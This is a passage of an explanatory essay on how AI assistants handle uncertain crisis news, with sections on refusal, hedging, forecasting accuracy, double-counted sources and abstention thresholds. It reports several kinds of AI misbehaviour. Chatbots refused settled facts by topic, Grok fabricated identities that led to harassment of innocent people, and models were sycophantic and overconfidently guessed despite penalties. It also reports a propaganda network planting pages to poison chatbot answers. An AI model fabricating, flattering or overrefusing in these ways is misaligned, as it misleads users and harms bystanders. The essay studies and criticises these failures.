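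In Minneapolis in January 2026, a masked agent of the US immigration service ICE shot and killed Renee Good, and X users asked Grok to unmask him. A picture of a masked man doesn't show his face, so Grok made one up. The invented face then spread with the name Steve Grove attached. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the victims include people of that name, and at least two unrelated men were reportedly harassed. Neither more searching nor better calibration would have fixed this request, and the only good response was to say that the picture couldn't show who he was.

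The best-documented harm to one person comes from Britain. In 2026 police released footage of officers arresting Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, as he lay dying of stab wounds. Grok named Christi Hill as one of the officers, but she had left the force in April 2024, some 20 months before the arrest. Q Radio reported that she received online abuse and that the police moved her to a safe location. Full Fact found the same false claim circulating about one of her former colleagues.

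Grok has also invented details about a real suspect. After a gunman killed two firefighters in Idaho in June 2025, a screenshot of Grok's account of the gunman's background went viral. *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025) reported that the authorities had found no adult criminal record in a national check.

We can't tell from these cases how often chatbots misidentify people. Reporters found them because the chatbots got it wrong, and many involve Grok partly because it answers in public on X. If ChatGPT names the wrong man in a private conversation, nobody else sees it. The chatbot's share of the blame is also hard to measure. The rumour about Mallinson was already spreading when users asked Grok about it, and some people would have believed it anyway.

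An assistant has strong reason not to guess a suspect's name when the police haven't named anyone. Most users lose nothing if it says "the police have not named a suspect," because few of them need the name that night, and a wrong name can force someone out of their home. The same reasoning doesn't justify refusing to say whether Kirk was alive, since reliable reports of his death were easy to find by the time Perplexity denied it.

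### What people do when an assistant refuses

The largest experiment with refusal so far concerned elections. In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered, and during 2024 Gemini responded to such questions by suggesting Google Search. Microsoft's Copilot also refused to answer them. In June 2024 Wired found that both chatbots refused to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election, which had been settled for more than three years. Because they refused based on the topic, regardless of the evidence, they withheld established facts along with doubtful claims.

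OpenAI chose a milder approach and had ChatGPT send people to other sources. The company said that on election day in November 2024 and the day after, about two million responses directed people to the Associated Press, Reuters or similar outlets for results. It didn't say how many people checked those outlets.

After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta programmed its assistant to give a generic reply instead of answering questions about the attack. Some users took the refusal for political censorship. Meta later explained that it had wanted to avoid spreading errors, and admitted that it should have updated the replies sooner. In a small number of cases the assistant answered anyway, and sometimes denied that the shooting had happened.

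Google's restrictions remained after the election, and in March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined political questions, sometimes including who the US president was. By August, the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit had stopped refusing to answer. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* interpreted the change as a sign that chatbots had become less willing to admit ignorance. In 2026, Forum AI was able to grade four chatbots' answers about elections.

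None of this shows what people did after a refusal. They might have gone to an official source, believed a rumour, put off a decision or kept asking until they got an answer. There is very little direct evidence from emergencies, and the best indirect evidence comes from situations where officials, rather than chatbots, stopped giving information.

Jones, Thompson, Dunkel Schetter and colleagues (2017), in *Distress and rumor exposure on social media during a campus lockdown*, surveyed 3,890 students a week after a shooting led to a lockdown at their American university. Students who had turned to Twitter for critical updates reported seeing more conflicting information, and those who saw more of it reported more acute stress. The survey can't establish which caused which, since the most frightened students may have searched hardest. But it fits the worry that people who lack information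 turn to whatever is circulating.

Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert to phones on 13 January 2018. It posted a correction on Twitter after about 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send one to phones. In the 25 minutes between the two corrections, an assistant that declined to discuss ongoing events would have been useless to somebody sheltering in a bathroom, when reporting the agency's post would have ended their scare.

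A refusal does less harm when the person has a better source to turn to. According to a study cited by Popular Information, only a quarter of American AI users get news from chatbots, and most of those do so sporadically, so many people already get news elsewhere. But the alternatives may be worse. In NPR's test, search engines did worse than chatbots on foreign propaganda.

Asking a chatbot to reconsider can correct an error or introduce one. AFP reported that Grok claimed one scene from the Bondi attack showed a cyclone, and corrected this only after a user pressed it to re-evaluate. A user who presses a chatbot to confirm a rumour may just as easily get it to agree. According to Defense One, a Princeton paper from February 2026 found that chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user, gives people false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases.

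### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Developers might discourage an assistant from stating uncertainty because they expect users to trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested that expectation in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact, such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words without figures.

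That is reassuring, but an official statistic with a margin of error is very different from "I can't tell whether the bridge was hit". Someone reading unemployment figures doesn't have to make a decision in the next ten minutes, as someone asking about the bridge might.

Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to asking an assistant. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. Their answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

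Hedging lowered trust in that experiment, and the lower trust was useful, though people still followed some wrong answers that came with a hedge. The benefit also depends on the hedges appearing in the right places. An assistant that hedged everything would teach people to doubt its correct answers too, and in an emergency that could do more harm than the errors it prevented.

Without such signals, people tend to trust a model's answers too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants overestimated the accuracy of the model's default answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence brought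 participants' estimates closer to the truth.

Recent work on refusals mostly measures how people feel about them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 480 participants rate responses to requests that a model might consider harmful. Giving general information without the risky details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants' reasons for asking made little difference. Declining to guess while reporting what is known resembles this kind of partial answer, so users would probably prefer it to a flat refusal. But the study concerned potentially harmful requests, not uncertain news, and a preference isn't evidence that people make better decisions.

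### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

A false alarm could do lasting damage if it leads people to ignore later warnings. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely in the United States, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The comparison controlled for other influences on casualties, but the data couldn't show whether anyone had ignored a warning.

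Trainor, Nagele, Philips and Scott (2015) found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report having taken protective action. But people's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, which makes it hard to explain how the false alarms changed their behaviour.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action. Residents who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

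The disagreement may come from the regions and measures used, and nobody has resolved it. An experiment helps somewhat because it controls how many false alarms each person sees. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide on successive nights whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting aid. More false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow the advice. Adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions more than modest cuts in false alarms did.

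Missed events also damage trust. In a survey of residents of tornado-prone regions, Ripberger, Silva, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) found that people who perceived more false alarms or more missed tornadoes trusted the weather service less, and that those with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. An assistant can't protect its credibility just by refusing more often.

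The tornado results may understate the effect for chatbots. False tornado warnings usually came when a real storm was nearby, so people can regard them as near misses. People have no such reason to excuse a chatbot that invents a missile strike. But they may blame only the chatbot and keep trusting the sirens. No study has yet settled which happens.

### Who is hurt by which error

The same mistake harms some people much more than others. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the American stock market fell sharply and recovered within minutes. A trader who sold at the bottom had still lost money after the report was corrected, while a tourist planning to visit Washington the following week lost nothing.

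The most important considerations are what the person will do next and whether they can undo it. The table applies these to five people who might ask an assistant for help. Its entries are judgments informed by the cases above, not measurements. It leaves out people like Mallinson and Hill, who were harmed by answers to questions they did not ask.

| Who asks, and what | False denial | False alarm | Bare refusal |
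|---|---|---|---|
| Resident: "Is there a missile alert for my district?" | Stays in the open and may die | Runs for shelter needlessly, and may react more slowly next time | Loses minutes finding the official alert |
| Traveller: "Has the airport closed?" | Travels to a closed airport and may get stranded near the danger | Misses a flight that leaves, perhaps the last one | Has to reach the airline, whose lines may be busy |
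| Relative abroad: "Was my mother's street hit?" | Stops trying to reach her when she may need help | Spends hours in needless fear and may alarm the family | Searches social media, where rumours and fake pictures circulate |
| Official: "Is this ship carrying nuclear components?" | Lets a real threat pass | Orders force against an innocent crew | Loses little if staff can check the evidence, more if the decision can't wait |
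| Trader: "Have tankers stopped using the strait?" | Keeps a position that loses value once the news is confirmed | Sells just before the price recovers | Falls behind rivals who have better sources |

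## Getting a probability that is worth giving

An assistant can't weigh a false denial against a false alarm without knowing roughly how likely the event is. A language model will produce a number whenever someone asks, but getting one that reflects the evidence takes six steps: fix the event and the date, search, separate independent reports from copies, start from a base rate, adjust it for the evidence, and note the time.

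### Fixing the event and searching for it

Nobody can put a probability on "Will the ceasefire hold?" without deciding what would break it. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have to define this in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reproduces a market question about whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. Drone, missile and air strikes on either country's soil or on its official embassies and consulates counted, but intercepted missiles did not.

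A model's answer to this question cited missiles fired on the day of the ceasefire and concluded that it was "effectively broken within hours". The word "effectively" suggests that the model was answering a looser question than the one written. Under the market's rules, the answer depends only on whether a missile got through.

Users rarely supply such rules, so the assistant has to. "Has the harbour bridge been hit?" might become "Had a missile or drone struck any part of the harbour bridge by 15:00 today?" A vague word like "escalate" needs a measure. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, included a question about whether deaths in an armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level within 30 days.

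The assistant should then search for evidence, which is the step where most errors arose in the test on BBC news. It needs evidence on both sides, in the local language as well as English. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* warns that GDELT, a large news database, indexes mainly English-language sources and misses most reporting in languages such as Hausa, Tigrinya and Burmese.

### Separating reports from copies

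The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study of consciousness in AI, uses the example to warn against counting the same evidence twice. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would give the man somewhat better evidence than a second copy would, but weaker evidence than two independent reports.

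News agencies sell stories to many outlets, so a search can return the same report from dozens of sites. Shared quotations, the same unnamed official or an agency credit at the foot of the page suggest a common origin. Two reports are independent if the reporters learned of the event from separate sources, for example one from a hospital and the other from satellite pictures.

A model may notice that two reports share an origin and still treat them as independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier research in which models identified where the evidence came from but did not always use that information. Telling a model to count copies once can also make it underrate reports that aren't copies. This effect was small in one earlier experiment, at most 0.12 in log odds, or about three percentage points for an event near 50%.

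### Starting from a base rate and adjusting it

A base rate is how often events of the same kind occur, leaving aside the evidence specific to this case. It is often lower than people expect. In one tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the answer to 80% of the yes-or-no questions was no. In the prompt for its own AI forecasters, Metaculus asks what will happen if nothing changes and tells them that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

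*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how more news can make forecasts less accurate, includes a stronger prompt with a reminder that most questions of this kind resolve to no and an instruction to move far from the base rate only for "concrete, confirmed developments". This is sensible for forecasts, but it could lead a model to deny an event that has already happened. People asked whether US forces had captured Maduro because something had happened that morning, so the answer is probably yes more often for questions about breaking news than for questions in a forecasting tournament.

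Suppose someone asks about the harbour bridge after seeing a rumour on social media that it has been hit. Suppose also that one in ten rumours that a particular bridge has been hit turns out to be true. The base rate is then 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This rate already accounts for the rumour, so the assistant shouldn't count the rumour again as evidence.

The assistant finds a wire story quoting a local official who says a missile struck the bridge. Suppose that such a story would appear in 60% of cases where the bridge had been hit and 15% of cases where it hadn't. Dividing 60 by 15 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures how strongly the story favours a hit. Bayes' rule in odds form says:

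new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 4 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 4/13, or about 31%.

Now suppose that five websites carry the wire story and the assistant treats them as five independent reports. It multiplies by 4 five times, and the odds become 1,024 to 9:

| What the assistant counts | Odds | Probability of a hit |
|---|---|---|
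| Base rate only | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The wire story, once | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The wire story, five times | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| The wire story once, plus ship-tracking data | 24 to 9 | 73% |

The last row adds evidence that doesn't depend on the official. Ships have begun turning back before the bridge, which is six times as likely if a missile has hit it as if none has, so the probability should rise. The four extra copies of the first story each have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't justify any increase, because once that story existed they would have appeared whether or not the official was right.

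Some forecasting systems discount all the evidence by a fixed amount to allow for overlap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested this by raising every likelihood ratio to a power below 1, and found that 0.35 worked best. Applied to the five copies here, that power would give 56%, which is much better than 99% but still too high. It would also weaken the ship-tracking evidence, which needs no discount. Tracing the sources takes more work but avoids both errors.

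Murphy's results also suggest that the assistant shouldn't trust a model to supply the likelihood ratios. The system asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, then updated the odds from those ratings. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 80 questions, the explicit calculation scored about 0.117 at best, even though Murphy had tuned the power on those same questions. A model that revised its own estimate after each search scored about 0.088.

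A developer can still use the odds formula to check a model's probability. If the model gives 99% when every page it found traces back to one official, that number is wrong, regardless of how the model reached it.

### Noting the time

The estimate needs a time because evidence can predate the event. If the strike is rumoured to have happened at 14:30, a port authority bulletin from 14:10 that mentions no damage is irrelevant, though a model could easily read it as a denial.

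A forecast should also change as its deadline approaches, even without news. Suppose two governments have a 10% chance each day of signing a ceasefire. With seven days left, the chance they sign in time is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. With one day left, it is 10%. An assistant that repeats last week's 52% on the final day is badly wrong.

### How models forecast the war with Iran

In March 2026, Li, Li and Zhou tested five models on a war that was not in their training data (*When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, 2026). They chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March, and for each one gave the models earlier news from 12 outlets. They asked 42 questions in total, all of which later events could settle, and the models had to end each answer with a probability.

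The score was 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would earn 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economics and logistics, at 0.79, followed by the outbreak of the war at 0.74. They scored 0.67 both on the spread of the war to other countries and on political signals from Iran's leaders.

When Qatar halted gas production, the models scored an average of 0.88 on whether gas prices would rise significantly. They averaged only 0.18 on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, because they gave this a probability of about 82% and it had not happened when the researchers marked the answers. Prices respond fairly predictably to a cut in supply, but a government under attack may have reasons for keeping a treaty that outsiders don't know about.

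These scores are rough. The measure rewards exaggeration. A model that believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 if it says 70% and 0.70 if it says 100%. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63, perhaps partly because it gave more cautious numbers. The questions also had no deadlines, and the team scored an event as a "no" if it had not occurred by the time of writing. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning.

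Some later news also seems to have leaked into the articles. In an answer for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 names Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, although the study's timeline dates his succession to 3 March. The same answer describes Iranian missile strikes as already under way, then gives a 95% chance that Iran will retaliate. News sites often update a page after publishing it, which may explain the leak. The scores for the first days may therefore be too high.

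The study also kept every copy of a syndicated story, on the grounds that a forecaster would see the same duplicates in real life. That makes the test realistic, but nobody can tell from it how much the repetition inflated the models' numbers.

### When strikes and diplomacy are both likely

On 27 February the team asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran, and separately whether it could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The scores for each question imply these probabilities:

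| Model | US strikes Iran | US puts sanctions or diplomacy first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% | 126% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% | 126% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% | 135% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% | 140% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% | 140% |

If the two outcomes exclude each other, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The models' higher totals are partly defensible because, without a deadline, the United States could favour diplomacy this week and attack next month. But the models' explanations suggest another cause. On the question about strikes, they generally wrote about the size of the American deployment. On the question about diplomacy, GPT-5.4 stressed reports of progress at the talks in Geneva and treated the same deployment as leverage.

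Each question thus led the model to focus on evidence for the outcome the question named. A user who asked GPT-5.4 "Will there be strikes?" would have heard that war was likely, while one who asked "Will they keep negotiating?" would have been reassured. The model had no single estimate behind the two answers. Scaling the two probabilities down so that they add up to 100% gives about 56% for strikes, a much weaker warning than the original 75%, and the strikes began the next day.

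A developer can look for this fault by asking about an event and its opposite in separate conversations, with the same deadline. If the model gives 75% to "strikes by 7 March" and 60% to "no strikes by 7 March", the wording is affecting the numbers. Asking the model to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes makes the numbers consistent, though they can still be wrong.

### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

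The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on tournament questions. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had also reached superforecaster level.

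The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. According to *The copier line*, a reanalysis of the benchmark, the superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions but counts as much as their score on 521 questions from datasets.

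Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. That lead is far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

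The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said they were now close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support him.

The systems that do this well typically run many searches and combine several forecasts. The writer Scott Alexander estimated in November that ordinary chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Metaculus built simpler bots from a general model, a news search and one standard prompt, and none of them reached the top ten in the spring tournament.

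Tournament questions also differ from questions in a crisis. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and says that Good Judgment's clients ask about novel geopolitical problems with little data. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a reason to make it. The leading systems in Murphy's comparison also received the current market price for each market question, but somebody asking about a bridge an hour after an explosion will rarely find a market.

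Few studies report forecasting accuracy on conflict separately. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions settled after the Claude models' training, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from giving every question the same base rate. On geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, worse than a small Qwen model from 2024. But there were only 34 geopolitical questions, and newer models with search would probably do better, so developers can't use these figures to judge how far to trust a current assistant on a war.

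### Reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is about a claim is to ask it for a probability. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a developer can show it the claim "A missile has hit the harbour bridge", ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree.

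The probability a model states can change with the wording, as it did in the forecasts of strikes and diplomacy. Developers can instead use the probability the model assigns to the word "true", but some products don't give them access to word probabilities. This probability also still depends on how the claim is phrased and what the model has just read.

Repeated samples can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast five times whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The five estimates varied widely and averaged 57%, but the site did not display the name. Only one run, which ended at 28%, gave proper weight to the fact that the site's maps were static images that people had to edit by hand. A developer who saw only the average would have missed this argument, the best of the five, but the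 wide spread was a reason to read the individual runs.

Agreement between runs can also depend on how a developer sets up the model. When Murphy had Gemini keep a running summary of the evidence for and against the event, the typical spread between its runs on market questions fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and its accuracy improved. With the same setup, GPT-5.4's runs agreed slightly less and its accuracy did not improve. A developer therefore has to use each system's past results to learn how much a given level of agreement means.

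All these signals fail together when the sources share an error, because none of them tests whether the sources are right. Suppose the official in the wire story confused the harbour bridge with another one. The model reads five copies of the story and gives the claim a probability of 99%. The word "true" also gets a high probability because the claim fits everything the model has read, and ten repeated runs agree because they find the same story.

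Asking other models helps less than it seems to. In the Polymarket study, Li and colleagues found that different models tended to make large errors on the same events, with an average correlation of 0.62 on questions settled after the main training cutoff. A majority vote among the chatbots NewsGuard asked about the cargo flights to Iran would have confirmed the false story.

Developers can correct a model that is generally overconfident. If events it rates at 90% happen only 75% of the time, they can fit a curve to its past forecasts and use the curve to lower new ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The correction works on average, so it can't identify the one false wire story. To account for that risk, the assistant has to ask what probability the common source alone justifies. In the bridge example, this is 31%,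 regardless of how confident the model sounds.

### Planted stories

Some people publish copies on purpose. In 2025 NewsGuard reported that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, was publishing false stories in bulk to get them into chatbots' answers. Such a network doesn't need many human readers if search tools find its pages.

An assistant can be cautious about each page and still be misled by planted pages. Suppose ten of them report that a missile hit the bridge, and the assistant treats each as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying by 1.5 ten times turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 58 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to 87%. If the network behind the pages would have published the claim whether or not it was true, the correct ratio for all ten together is 1, and the probability should stay at 10%.

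Planted stories are most dangerous in the first hours, when there are few genuine reports to outnumber them. A list of trusted outlets is only a partial defence, as the cargo-flight story showed. The assistant also needs to find out who first made the claim and how that person could have known. Pages from sites that share an owner, or that repeat one another's text, should count as one source at most.

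The opposite mistake is to treat a planted story as evidence that the event didn't happen. Propagandists sometimes spread true reports when it suits them, and the fake pictures of Maduro spread when he really had been captured. If the assistant can't trace any of the pages to someone who could have seen the bridge, it should ignore them and keep the base rate of 10%.

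## Choosing between yes or no, a probability and silence

In the bridge example, an assistant that counted the wire story once put the chance of a missile hit at 31%. Answering "no" is more likely to be right than answering "yes", but it would be wrong about three times in ten. Whether the assistant should take that risk depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer.

### When a guess is worth the risk

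Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for a correct yes or no and 0 for abstaining, and loses k points for a wrong answer. If its best guess has a chance p of being right, committing earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. That is more than 0 when p(1 + k) is more than k, so the assistant should commit when

p > k / (1 + k)

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this threshold rule to Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. Engineers usually call it Chow's rule.

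| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Commit when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, so always guess |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which recommends this kind of scoring for language models, mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which actually gives a threshold of 67%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) has the correct penalty of 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that is easier to remember, in which abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so guessing improves your expected score only when you are more than 75% sure.

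On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. If "yes" has a 31% chance, "no" has 69%. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. A model then has no reason to abstain on any yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer scores at least as well on average, with a tie only when the evidence is perfectly balanced. The same penalty can favor abstaining on a question like "Which city was hit?", because the likeliest of ten cities may have only a 20% chance.

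For the bridge, answering "no" is better than abstaining when k is below about 2.2 (69% divided by 31%). So if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should abstain.

No source gives the right value of k. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to base the penalty on real harms, because these differ by problem, application and group of users. It suggests stating a threshold in each test question instead, even an arbitrary one. That works in a test, but someone asking about a missile won't include a scoring rule, so the developer has to choose one.

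### When one error is worse than the other

A single penalty treats false denials and false alarms as equally bad, which they rarely are for someone in danger. Suppose the harm to the user is 100 for a false denial, 20 for a false alarm, 5 for an abstention and 0 for a correct answer. Let p now stand for the probability that the event happened. The average harm is 100p from saying no and 20(1 − p) from saying yes. Saying no is less harmful than abstaining when 100p is below 5, so p must be below 5%. Saying yes is less harmful than abstaining when 20(1 − p) is below 5, so p must be above 75%. Between those thresholds, the assistant should say neither yes nor no.

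Here are the average costs for the bridge. The top row imagines that the port authority has just reported normal traffic.

| What the assistant counts | Probability of a hit | Cost of "no" | Cost of "yes" | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh all-clear from the port | 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 5 | No |
| Base rate only | 10% | 10 | 18 | 5 | Abstain |
| The wire story, once | 31% | 31 | 13.8 | 5 | Abstain |
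| The wire story plus ship tracking | 73% | 73 | 5.4 | 5 | Abstain, just |
| The wire story, five times | 99% | 99 | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |

When the probability is 31%, "no" is the answer most likely to be right, but it also has the highest average loss of the three. The bottom row shows the effect of double counting on the decision. An assistant that mistakes five copies of one report for five separate reports will say "yes" and expect almost no loss, but the actual average loss is 13.8.

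Abstaining can be the best choice only if its penalty is low enough. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the limit as the product of the two error penalties divided by their sum, which here is 100 × 20 / 120, or about 16.7. When p is one in six, answering yes and answering no have the same expected penalty, also about 16.7. This is the highest expected penalty an assistant faces if it always picks the better guess, so if the penalty for abstaining is higher, one of the two guesses is always better.

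The example also assumes that the penalty for abstaining is 5 whether or not the event happened. But when a resident asks about a missile alert, "I can't tell" does little harm if there is no missile and a great deal if one is on its way. Hu's general version of the rule lets the penalty differ between the two cases. If it is 20 when the event is real and 2 when it isn't, the assistant should abstain when the probability is between about 2% and 47%. Above that range it should say "yes", even if the event is slightly less likely than not.

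Hu remarks that people can often say how bad each kind of error would be but generally don't know how bad abstaining would be. One alternative, which he credits to Pietraszek, is to limit how often the system may abstain and then minimize the harm from its errors within that limit. This suits a factory inspecting a steady stream of parts but works poorly for breaking news, because the share of questions that nobody can answer yet jumps on the day of an attack, and a fixed limit would force the assistant to guess that day.

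### When the probabilities are wrong, or the model ignores the rule

Both thresholds depend on the assistant's probabilities being accurate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors. Suppose that events the assistant rates at 80% happen only 65% of the time. The assistant says "yes" because 80% is above 75%, with a calculated average penalty of 4. The actual average is 7, which is more than the penalty of 5 for abstaining.

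*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, also warns against using Chow's rule with estimated probabilities. A developer can correct the probabilities before applying the rule, or try many pairs of thresholds on past questions with known answers and keep the pair with the lowest total loss. The thresholds for yes and no need separate tuning, because a model's probabilities may be too extreme in only one direction.

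The developer should also apply the thresholds in code instead of describing them to the model. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and abstaining would score 0. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, so it would do far better by never answering.

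Abstaining more often doesn't prove that a model is accounting for the stakes either. Moon tested small open models with the threshold at 75% and found that adding a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

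### Why one yes or no can't serve everyone

Under Chow's rule, the assistant answers yes, answers no or abstains, and it abstains when the probability falls between the thresholds. It could instead give the probability. Weather forecasters have argued over this choice for decades and use a simple model to analyse it. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to the early twentieth century.

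In this cost-loss model, a person can protect against an event by paying a cost C, which they pay whether or not the event happens. If they don't protect and it does happen, they suffer a loss L. Going unprotected therefore costs pL on average, and protecting is worthwhile when pL is more than C. In other words:

protect when p > C / L

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a power cut tonight. A pharmacist and a restaurant owner each have refrigerated stock worth 1,000. The pharmacist can move hers to a hospital for 20, so she should protect it if the probability is above 2%. The restaurant owner would have to hire a generator for 300, so his threshold is 30%. Going unprotected costs each of them 200 on average. If they act on whatever the assistant tells them, their average costs are:

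| Answer | Pharmacist | Restaurant owner |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the power will fail" | 20 | 300 |
| "No, it won't" | 200 | 200 |
| "20%" | 20 | 200 |
| Abstain | 20 if her fallback belief is above 2%, otherwise 200 | 300 if his fallback belief is above 30%, otherwise 200 |

Answering "yes" makes the restaurant owner overspend by 100, and answering "no" costs the pharmacist an extra 180. Only giving the probability leads both of them to the cheapest outcome. When the assistant abstains, each of them acts on a fallback belief, their own estimate of the probability. If rumours have convinced them both that the chance of a power cut is 40%, the restaurant owner hires a generator he doesn't need. If they both think power cuts never happen, the pharmacist leaves her stock where it is.

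A probability is useful to both people even if the assistant knows nothing about their finances. If a user mentions what is at stake, the assistant can do the division and say whether protecting is worthwhile. Richardson writes that without this information, nobody can choose a suitable threshold for the user.

### How sure to be before saying no

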